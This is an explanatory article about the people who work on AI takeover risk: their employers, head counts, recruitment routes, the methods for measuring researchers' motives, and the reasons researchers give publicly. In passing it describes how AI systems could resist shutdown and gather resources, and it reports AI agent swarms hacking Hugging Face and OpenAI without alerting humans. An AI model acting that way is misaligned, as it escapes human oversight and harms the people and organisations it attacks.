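# Why researchers work on AI takeover risk, and how organisations should describe their missions to recruits

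## Who works on AI takeover risk and who recruits them

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says that after a takeover, anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent a training method central to ChatGPT and now leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Takeover is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A small field of researchers, policy specialists and support staff works to reduce this and other dangers from AI.

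*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sets out their usual argument. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, since such systems could do the work of engineers or managers. Developers cannot yet reliably control which goals a system picks up in training. A system with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to the goal and gather resources, because all of these help it succeed. A capable enough system, or millions of copies of one, might then defeat human attempts to stop it. Competition between companies and between governments could lead people to build such systems before adequate safeguards exist. The argument concludes that one more person working on the problem may make a large difference, because few people do so now and progress looks possible.

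The likelihood of an AI takeover is a matter of opinion. Christiano sees a high risk within three years, and roughly even odds if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he says no model or comparable class of past events supports any particular number. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. Both figures predate the summer of 2026. That summer, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting humans. People can choose to work on takeover risk without sharing Christiano's estimate. 80,000 Hours holds that even a 1% chance of extinction would deserve very serious attention.

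### The employers

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety teams, who research ways to reduce the dangers of AI systems, and much larger capabilities staffs, who research ways to make the systems more capable. The companies have by far the most money and computing power, and their employees can study a model before anyone outside sees it. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

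Company staff give up some of their freedom to speak in exchange for that access. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that when the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed AI company staff about existential risk, it heard mostly from former employees. Current ones, he wrote, face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to talk. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of the companies, but several resignations in 2026 fit his account. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, publicly accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and wrote in an essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Many current staff do speak out, though. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers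 Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reported that by August 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development.

Non-profit research groups include METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an untrustworthy AI system under control. They rely largely on philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field. Their budgets are small by company standards. For example, Sampura Research, a non-profit that two former Google researchers launched in 2026, had raised $6.5 million by August, with another $4.2 million in pledges. Some groups test models before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. Staff at non-profits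 can say what they think about takeover more easily than company staff can, but a group that depends on a company for access, or on a single foundation for its budget, has a reason to be tactful.

Governments entered the field later. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, recruited technical staff from leading companies to evaluate their models, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with inspiring similar institutes elsewhere. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union has its AI Office. These bodies offer public money and a closeness to policy that no non-profit can match. They also tend to have rules on citizenship, security clearance and location, and to limit what officials may say in public. Elections can also affect their work. The Trump administration, for example, rescinded the executive order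 on AI that the Biden administration had issued in October 2023.

University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, give researchers the most freedom to publish and speak, but the least computing power. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the training of frontier models. Prestige was also a problem, because until quite recently most academics regarded people worried about existential risk as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Student demand has since become strong.

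### How many people

The most careful public count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author listed every organisation found in a search, looked at its website and estimated its staff, sometimes guessing what fraction of them worked on safety.

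The count is too high in some places and too low in others. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed from the centre did relevant work, and the list includes Apart Research twice. Another reader objected that the count omits everyone who does safety research without calling it that, especially in universities, and expected this omission to outweigh the other errors.

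Safety workers at AI companies are the hardest to count. The 2025 list includes about 105 across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading companies for their own figures, got none, and turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searches public profiles and web pages. Her column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported 373 safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. For Anthropic alone, the 2025 list has 40 people and Glass.ai counted 119, a number Anthropic called a material understatement. Different definitions must explain much of the gap. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships, outsiders who report bugs for rewards, and staff who protect users' mental health, and few people in these groups would describe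 their work as preventing a takeover.

No one has published a comparable head count for 2026. The closest figure comes from Qureshi (2026), who judges in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Those risks include misuse of AI by humans as well as takeover, so fewer people work on takeover itself. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, also from 80,000 Hours, reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety roles. This suggests that the 2025 count of 1,100 was too low or that people use the word "safety" loosely, since otherwise those former students would make up almost the whole field. Even a few thousand people is a small field, and Qureshi points out that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy,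 employs 3,000 to 4,000.

### What jobs are on offer

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills the job requires. The research tag appears on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, and operations and information security on about 19% each. The mix of skills depends heavily on the employer.

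| Employer | Postings | Commonest skills, as a share of that group's postings |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Government bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

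These groups account for 1,700 postings. The rest came from organisations that are harder to classify, many of them small companies. Two employers strongly affect the totals in the table. Anthropic posted 253 of the company jobs, and the UK's AI Security Institute posted 215 of the government ones.

Fewer than 40% of safety job postings at AI companies are tagged as research, while nearly half ask for information security skills, which include protecting models from theft and intrusion. Of 349 postings for leadership jobs, 52% asked for management skills and under 9% for research. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from 80,000 Hours, describes similar hiring needs. In it, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the largely technical training programme MATS, named research managers, executives, founders and support staff among the people the field lacks.

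The 80,000 Hours job board is a partial sample because many jobs, especially senior ones, are never publicly listed, and the board includes only openings that 80,000 Hours judges to have high potential for impact. Some postings are probably duplicates.

### The usual route in

That judgement matters because 80,000 Hours also often helps people early in their move into the field. It offers free individual advice, introductions and reading lists, and says in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* that it has helped over 1,000 people move into this work. It advises newcomers with useful skills to spend 20 to 200 hours learning about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. It warns that most people early in their careers will first need one to three years to build skills.

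The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. Many of them also hold some version of longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of people living hundreds of years from now and much later. Drawing on research she and colleagues at Princeton began in 2022, Ahmed (2023) wrote in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* that people from these and related communities made up the majority of AI safety advocates. She also saw growing numbers of newcomers with no such ties, who still had to pass through institutions that the older communities had shaped.

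After getting advice and reading, people often take a course. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and student groups at universities do similar work. The next stage is a fellowship, typically a few months of supervised research. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. One applicant, Garg, describes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) months of reading mentors' pages, project after project, and applying for positions in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far".

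A fellowship does not guarantee the last stage, a first job. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is the most prestigious programme and may well place its fellows better than others do. Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations (groups that recruit and train people for the field), expect programmes to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows for all other kinds of work. The research fellows alone would outnumber the entire field of 2025, on the lower count. Meanwhile, employers complain that they cannot fill posts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but only a few from qualified applicants for the job of helping to run it.

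### Claims that neither side can check

People choose among these courses, fellowships and jobs largely based on claims about impact. 80,000 Hours, for example, says that if BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 former students only 10% more likely to join the field, its seven staff would deserve credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption about the courses' counterfactual impact, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe what those students would have done otherwise, or how much 100 careers reduce the chance of an event that has not happened.

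A recruit weighing a job at an AI company also has to consider that the work might do harm. 80,000 Hours describes the impact of such jobs as "extremely varied and sometimes negative", and some campaigners fear that safety staff make a company look respectable while it builds ever more powerful models. The companies could answer some of the factual questions, but Olson could not get them to disclose even how many people they employ on safety.

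Employers also have to trust applicants' claims about their motives. They want people who will stay committed to preventing a takeover even when that requires sacrifice, and 80,000 Hours names sincere dedication as the trait most common among successful fieldbuilders. Applicants can read that too. Someone who mainly wants the salary, or to work close to the most advanced models, can take the same courses, learn the same arguments and give the same interview answers as someone whose main fear is a takeover. The interviewer has little besides those answers to tell them apart.

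## How researchers' motives are measured

Social scientists who study why people go into research want to know the underlying motive, which is whatever in fact moves a person. Nobody can observe that directly, but they can record a stated motive, the reason a person gives for a choice. Hardly any of their work concerns AI. Their subjects are mostly biologists, engineers and other scientists with PhDs, but both their methods and their mistakes would carry over to studies of people who work on takeover risk.

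### Gold, ribbon and puzzle

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that the main reward in science is recognition from other scientists, and that it goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. His evidence was the behaviour of scientists, including Galileo, Newton and many lesser figures, who had fought over who discovered what first. Modest men fought too, and bystanders with nothing to gain took sides, so Merton blamed the way science rewards people more than vanity. On this view, recognition also brings money, because better-known scientists get better posts and larger grants.

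In *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization*, Lam (2010) studied academics who also patent, license or found companies, a group for whom one might expect money to matter most. She sorted their motives under three labels from the economists Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin: "gold" for money, "ribbon" for reputation and career, and "puzzle" for the satisfaction of the work itself. She interviewed 36 academics at five British research universities, then sent a questionnaire to about 3,100, of whom 734 replied. Those with links to industry rated eight possible reasons for those links.

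Personal income came last, with only 27% calling it important or very important, compared with 83% for research funding and 59% for intellectual curiosity. Lam then used the same answers to compare scientists who had commercialised their research with those who had only collaborated with companies. Income was the motive that most distinguished the two groups. Each standard deviation increase in the income motive multiplied the odds of commercial work by an estimated factor of about 1.8, while curiosity made no detectable difference. The two results are compatible because most of these scientists wanted funding whether or not they founded companies, while the smaller number who valued income highly were more likely to have commercialised their research. Anyone who asks what motivates a group should therefore decide whether they mean the reason most members share or the reason that distinguishes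 members from everyone else.

Lam has no separate label for prosocial motivation, the wish to benefit other people through one's work. She found it in her interviews, especially among life scientists who wanted a treatment to reach patients, and classed it as "puzzle" because people with this motive act without any outside reward. That classification suits work on AI takeover poorly, because a person might find the research tedious and do it anyway out of fear of a takeover. A study of the field would need a fourth label for such people.

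### Rating scales

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) used a larger sample and also measured performance. Its data came from 1,707 PhD scientists and engineers doing research and development in companies, who had answered the 2001 and 2003 rounds of a US National Science Foundation survey with a response rate of about 80%. They rated the importance of seven job features from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge averaged 3.75, independence 3.56, salary 3.49, advancement 3.42, job security 3.40 and responsibility 3.35. Contribution to society had the lowest average, at 3.25.

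These ratings don't establish that industrial scientists care least about society. Respondents give up nothing by rating an item highly, and these respondents rated every item highly, so only half a point separates the top of the list from the bottom. Someone can call both salary and social contribution "very important" without revealing which they would give up for the other. There was also practically no correlation between how highly people rated salary and how much they earned.

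The ratings help predict what people produce. Respondents reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years, and Sauermann and Cohen compared those numbers with the ratings, controlling for field, experience, type of work and many other factors. A combined score for challenge and independence that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 19% more patent applications. For salary, the figure was about 16%. The strength of people's wish to contribute to society was not associated with how many applications they had. These results don't support treating an interest in money as a sign of a poor researcher, at least in companies and when output is measured by patents.

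It is less certain whether motives affect patenting or the reverse. People who earn little from their inventions may tell themselves that money never mattered, and people who succeed at hard problems may come to like them. To guard against this, Sauermann and Cohen used ratings from 2001 and patents reported in 2003, but the patents covered five years, so some must predate the ratings. In a better check, they tested whether patenting predicted a change in a person's ratings between the two survey rounds, and it did not. The ratings were also fairly stable, with 77% of respondents giving intellectual challenge the same score both times.

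People who choose different kinds of employer may also differ in their motives before they start work. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 PhD students in science and engineering. The students who preferred a research career in industry cared less about independence, publishing, recognition from peers and basic research than those who preferred academia, and more about salary and access to resources. This is an example of sorting, in which the terms of a job attract some kinds of people and put off others. If a survey found that safety staff at AI companies rate salary more highly than staff at non-profits do, the companies might have changed their staff's motives, or the staff might already have had those motives when they applied. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings from before they took the job.

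### Pay that people give up

A more demanding test of a motive is how much a person will give up for it. When workers accept lower pay for a job with a feature they value, economists call the difference in pay a compensating differential. If scientists value the freedom to publish, firms that allow it should be able to hire them for less.

Comparing salaries at firms that allow publishing with salaries at firms that forbid it gives the wrong estimate of how publishing affects pay, because the best scientists tend both to earn more and to work at firms that allow it. Employers can judge ability from interviews and references, but an economist who has only salary data cannot separate the effect of ability from the effect of publishing.

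Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) got round the problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Williams (2015) explains the method in detail in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides for economics students at MIT. Biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post often receive several offers at about the same time. Because each biologist's ability, training and ambition are the same across those offers, comparing them removes the effect of these traits from the estimate, along with any others the economist cannot observe.

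Take two invented candidates, each with two offers.

| | Job that allows publishing | Job that forbids it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidate | $120,000 | $132,000 | −$12,000 |
| Weaker candidate | $80,000 | $88,000 | −$8,000 |

Suppose two scientists each have two job offers, one that allows publishing and one that forbids it. The stronger candidate takes the job that allows publishing, at $120,000, and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, at $88,000. Someone who sees only the accepted jobs will conclude that publishing jobs pay $32,000 more. But the full set of four offers shows that, for each candidate, the publishing job pays about 9% less than the other one.

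Even this comparison does not measure the taste for publishing on its own. Firms may allow publishing because it makes their research better, for example by keeping staff in touch with outside colleagues, and some of that gain may reach the scientist as pay. In the model that Williams presents, the wage offered to a scientist is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here γ is the scientist's ability, and S is 1 if the firm takes part in open science and 0 if it does not. The basic value of ability to a firm is β₀, the extra value it has in a firm that does open science is β, and φ is the scientist's share of that extra value. How much the scientist likes open science is α. Subtracting the offer without open science from the offer with it cancels γβ₀ and leaves γ(φβ − α), which depends on the scientist's share of the productivity gain minus their taste for science. If the stronger candidate's $120,000 offer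 includes $5,000 from that gain, they give up $17,000 for the publishing itself, although the offers differ by only $12,000. In this model, the observed pay discount is therefore a lower limit on the taste for science.

Stern surveyed biologists about their job offers and collected 164 offers from 66 people who had more than one. He recorded the starting salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the recruit could continue their postdoctoral research. Among offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. This expected difference did not appear when he compared offers across different people.

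According to Williams, the method assumes that the offers are equally serious and that people with several offers resemble other candidates. It also assumes that employers that favour open science don't know more about the candidates than other employers do, and don't differ in other hidden ways that affect productivity. Stern could check some of these assumptions, and found that accepted offers looked much like declined ones and that candidates with one offer looked much like those with several. But 66 biologists is a small sample, and no statistical method can remove differences between jobs that the survey did not record. For example, a firm that allows publishing may also have kinder managers.

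ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes a later study that tracked applications as well as offers. High-ability graduates in the study earned roughly 20% less in startups than their peers in established firms, and those who joined startups put a high value on autonomy and working with the newest technology. Applications are useful evidence because they show whom a job attracts before the employer has chosen anyone. Many people in the study wanted to work at startups, so the startups could pick the most talented.

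Someone who accepts lower pay must be getting something in return, but the pay cut alone does not show what. A biologist may take a lower-paid job that allows publishing out of love of open science, or because publications will lead to a better salary in five years. An employer should care which, since a biologist with the second motive will ask for a raise or leave. Similarly, a researcher who turns down an AI company for a non-profit at half the salary may fear an AI takeover, or may want to live near friends or impress people who look down on the companies.

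### Reasons and their audiences

One way to measure researchers' motives is to ask them, but the sociologist C. Wright Mills warned in 1940 against treating such answers as reports of what is in someone's mind. In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, he pointed out that people mostly state motives when somebody questions what they are doing, and that they give reasons the questioner is likely to accept. Each setting has its own stock of acceptable reasons, which Mills called its "vocabulary of motive". He thought these reasons also influence behaviour, because people expect to have to justify themselves and may not do something if they can find no acceptable reason for it.

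Cook (2022), in *Optimists at Heart*, shows researchers giving different reasons to different audiences, though he was not testing Mills. He read the AI papers from a 2021 conference on games and found that they justified the work as a way to cut developers' costs, serve a profitable industry or give AI systems new abilities. None mentioned that the researcher found the subject interesting. When Cook surveyed authors from that conference and one other, personal interest scored 4.7 out of 5, higher than any other motive. He had only 27 replies and tells readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal, but the contrast with the papers is clear. The researchers may have been honest in both places, since they write papers to show reviewers that the work is useful, while Cook was asking why they chose to do it.

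Survey researchers usually think about the problem more narrowly, as social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. They assume that the respondent has a true answer and adjusts it. Lam saw what looked like this bias in her interviews. Scientists with traditional academic values were uneasy when she brought up money. Some joked that the extra income would pay the mortgage or the school fees, and several attributed the interest in money to their wives. She suspected that her questionnaire understated the importance of income for the same reason. Scientists who identified with business showed no such unease, and one founder told her that making money was the whole point of a company.

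The direction of the bias therefore depends on who is listening. Someone applying to a non-profit that works to prevent an AI takeover has an incentive to stress the danger. When talking to computer scientists who consider such worries eccentric, the same person may instead say that the technical problems are interesting. If a survey recruits respondents through one of these circles, they will describe their motives in that circle's terms.

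Sauermann and Cohen had two reasons to think that the bias had not produced their main results. Nobody had asked respondents to explain their patents, so they had no performance to justify. Also, intellectual challenge and contribution to society sound equally admirable as motives, but they had quite different relationships with patenting. These are good reasons to trust the link between motives and patents, but weaker reasons to trust the averages, which Sauermann and Cohen advise reading with the bias in mind.

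### Asking indirectly

In a choice experiment, people choose between invented jobs. The researcher randomly varies features such as salary, city, employer and freedom to publish, and after enough choices can work out how much salary each feature is worth to respondents. If people choose a job that lets them publish and pays $100,000 as often as an otherwise identical job that doesn't let them publish and pays $110,000, the freedom to publish is worth about $10,000 to them. Respondents can show that money matters to them by picking higher-paid jobs, without having to say so.

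In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach used a simpler version of Stern's method. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in the opportunity to publish. This gave a price for each person, whereas Stern's method had given an average. The prices varied widely. Many respondents cared little about publishing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists tended to demand more money to give it up, so a firm that forbids publishing can save on salaries by hiring people who do not mind, but it may get weaker scientists. People's reasons for valuing publishing also helped predict their price, even among those who rated it equally important. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a later survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates, found some whom almost no salary would persuade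 to give up publishing.

The weakness of both designs is that respondents give up no real money, and an imaginary $300,000 is easy to turn down. When only one feature varies, respondents can also guess what the researcher is studying, and those who want to seem devoted to open science can name a high price. Varying many features at once hides the purpose better.

A list experiment hides each person's answers, even from the researcher. Suppose a researcher randomly splits 400 people into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I moved to a new city for this job". The other sees the same four and a fifth, "I would leave if the pay fell by a third". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% of people would leave if the pay fell by a third.

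A list experiment keeps individual answers private, but it makes the estimate much less precise. If the answers in each half have a standard deviation of about one statement, the margin of error with 400 people is roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points, so with an estimate of 40% the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. That is a serious drawback in so small a field. The method also doesn't protect anyone who finds all five statements true, because a count of five reveals their answer to each one. And it helps only with people who know their motive and would rather not admit it. Someone who mistakenly believes that they would stay for half the money will leave the fifth statement out of the count even if the answer is private.

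### The study that takeover research lacks

A good study of AI takeover researchers would start from Stern's design. Investigators would find people who had received at least two job offers in the same few months and collect the terms of every offer, including the ones they declined: salary, shares, location, freedom to publish, access to advanced models, and how much of the job concerned takeover. Stern's study used only 66 people, so even a small field could supply enough participants.

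Finding the right pairs of offers would be hard. An AI company typically differs from a non-profit in pay, prestige, computing power and freedom to speak, so it would be hard to tell from a choice between them how much any one of these mattered. Two offers from the same company, one on a safety team and one on a capabilities team, would be more informative, because the employer, the city and much of the prestige stay the same. A person who took the safety job for less money would have given up pay for something specific to safety work. That might still be the intellectual appeal of the problem, so the investigator would also need to ask candidates about their motives, preferably before the offers arrived, and then check whether the answers predicted the choices.

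The study would miss people who never apply for the better-paid job. Someone who rules out AI companies on principle may be giving up more pay than anyone else in the field, but has no rejected offer from which to measure it. Estimating what such people could earn, using the salaries of similar researchers who joined companies, would partly fill the gap. But the estimate would again be affected by differences in ability that the study can't observe, a problem Stern's method removes.

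Windfalls are another way to test motives. When a company lists on the stock market or lets staff sell shares, some employees suddenly have enough money to stop working. If they stay in the same job, salary was probably not what kept them there, although status, friends and interest in the work might have been. Leaving is harder to interpret, because a newly rich researcher may retire or may use the money to fund or found a non-profit working on the same danger. Anyone studying this would have to follow people for several years after the windfall and compare them with colleagues who joined slightly too late to benefit.

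Nobody appears to have published a study that uses declined offers, forgone pay or windfalls to measure the motives of researchers who work on AI takeover risk. The public evidence comes mainly from surveys and from what these researchers have said about themselves.

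## The reasons people give for the work

People who work on AI takeover risk often explain their reasons publicly in essays, social media posts and announcements of job changes. These statements can mislead, because people tend to give reasons they expect their audience to accept. But newcomers hear and repeat these reasons, which can lead to different jobs. Someone whose main aim is to stay alive might campaign to slow AI down, while someone who loves the technical problem might join the company with the best models.

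### Preventing a catastrophe for everyone

In September 2026 several Anthropic researchers wrote on social media that AI could kill everyone. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes one of them, Samuel Marks, on why he does safety research there: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes." His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers the risk from present models low but fears superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which could arrive quickly once AI systems improve themselves. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

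About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of losing all of them equals an average loss of 800 million lives, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. The figure is far higher for people who also give weight to future generations, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, but even a 1% chance would mean an average loss of 80 million lives.

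People who accept numbers this large do not always respond to them emotionally. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for about seven years before he joined Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, but admitted that when working on risks at such a scale "it's easy to lose emotional contact with the stakes". A dinner with colleagues in global health, who were weighing a grant that children's lives depended on, reminded him of the stakes.

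### Having a large effect in a small field

How much reason a person has to work on preventing a catastrophe depends on how much difference they would make, as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be. People who work on AI takeover risk often argue that one more person makes a large difference because so few others are working on the problem. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising projects, which leaves less promising ones for those who join later.

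A simple model makes the argument clearer. Suppose that every doubling of the field lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If n people already work in the field, one more would lower the chance by

0.01 × log₂((n + 1)/n)

With 2,000 people in the field, one more would lower the risk by about 7 in a million, which across 8 billion people means nearly 60,000 lives saved on average. With 200,000 people in the field, one more would achieve a hundredth as much. The one percentage point behind these figures is invented, and some safety work may even make matters worse. The claim that an extra person achieves more in a small field than in a large one is more secure, because it assumes only that each extra person adds less than the one before.

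Averages also hide differences between people. Carlsmith thinks his background especially suits him to his job at Anthropic, where he helps write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. But someone who takes a job for its effect must keep asking whether another job would have a larger one. He says the most likely reason he would leave is that he could have a larger effect elsewhere.

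### Protecting oneself and one's family

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted the statements by Marks and Hubinger, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A danger that near threatens the people who describe it and any children they have. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) also expected AI agents smarter than any living human within a couple of years, and warned that humanity may not survive their arrival.

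Neither man says he acts to save himself or his family. People mostly leave self-protection implicit in public statements, perhaps because it sounds less admirable than protecting everyone.

It is also a weak argument for spending a career on the problem. In the model above, one more researcher lowers everyone's risk of death, including their own, by 7 in a million. A regular driver could reduce their own risk more by giving up driving. Someone who cared only about their own survival would do better to let others do the research and benefit from it.

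Self-interest is a better reason to want AI development slowed. Carlsmith argues that even an "entirely selfish" person would probably gain if companies delayed superintelligence for at least a few years while researchers learned how to make it safe. Exceptions would include people who are old or seriously ill and whose best hope is a cure that advanced AI might find soon.

### Duty

Some people think they have an obligation to act even if their own effect is small. Coxon appealed to this obligation when he asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. His appeal depends on the premise that people who build a dangerous technology owe the public more than bystanders do.

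A duty to help prevent a takeover can conflict with a duty not to contribute to one. A safety researcher with an offer from an AI company may have both duties, since the research might reduce the danger while the company's other work increases it. Carlsmith says that everyone who joins Anthropic should face up to the serious chance that the company will cause, or help to cause, human extinction or disempowerment. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

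He still thinks some people are right to work at AI companies, including companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic. He offers no full argument for this and relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" about particular people he knows. He has better information about their work because he knows them, but also a reason to judge them kindly.

### Interest in the problem

Before he joined Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith hoped to have time one day to work out his own views on AI. The job gave him that time, along with a freer version of the philosophical career he had wanted as a graduate student. He calls the design of Claude's character a technical and philosophical challenge unprecedented in human history. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also wanted to see how one works.

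Unlike the argument from catastrophe, interest in the work doesn't depend on an estimate of the danger. Researchers who begin to doubt that the work is useful may carry on because they find it absorbing. This helps employers retain staff, but it can also keep people on a fascinating project after a duller one has become more important. Interest also gives them no particular reason to prefer safety work to capabilities work, since both involve hard problems and impressive AI systems.

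People can feel both interest and dread about the work. Carlsmith writes that part of him was excited about his new job and another part felt heavier. He says that designing the character of AI systems that may exceed human abilities "is not a game humanity is ready to play."

### Putting careful people inside the companies

Many safety researchers expect companies to build very powerful AI whether or not they join. An article NDTV carried in September 2026 describes two arguments for taking part. One is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some, just as engineers can study spacecraft safety on the ground but have to go to space to test it. The other is that if a careful company slows down, a less careful one will build very powerful AI first.

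Carlsmith argues more specifically that an AI company can do safety research on the most advanced models and publish it, show the public alarming model behaviour, set an example of how to test for danger, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do these things, though he distrusts any plan that relies on it doing so at crippling cost to its business.

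Carlsmith then goes through the objections, some of which concern the work itself. One is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would achieve little. He gives this some weight, but replies that a system could also cause a catastrophe by obeying flawed instructions, and that what the instructions say may affect how reliably a system follows them.

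A broader objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race to build more powerful AI, so each new employee strengthens a harmful organisation. Carlsmith thinks the company probably does more good than harm, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. He concedes that a fair comparison must also include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He does not treat the question as decisive, because one person's work can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

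Other critics say that people worried about takeover should campaign for limits on AI development from outside AI companies. Carlsmith supports such limits. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with present knowledge, and that the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else might do it anyway. But he says limits mainly provide time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. Evidence of danger from inside a company can also strengthen the case for limits.

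He has no full answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's talented people, and accepts that he is making this worse. Under terms he negotiated in advance, Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He worries that his views may drift towards those of his colleagues, and that his salary and shares may influence him, so he plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave.

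One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and urged Carlsmith to work for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had found the objections weaker than the critic did. The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic will do when safety becomes very expensive, and Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that the company would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the independent evaluator METR, is more pessimistic. He argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, careful employees may improve particular decisions but will struggle to change the pace of AI development.

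### What surveys have measured

These accounts come from a few unusually articulate people, most of them connected with one company. Surveys reach more people but cover motives only briefly.

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, and a separate group of about 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The questions, described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, covered personality, moral values and opinions about the field. Both groups scored high on compassion, the effective altruists more so, while the alignment researchers put more value on individual liberty. These scores don't show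 why people chose the work, since a compassionate person may still have gone into AI research for the puzzles.

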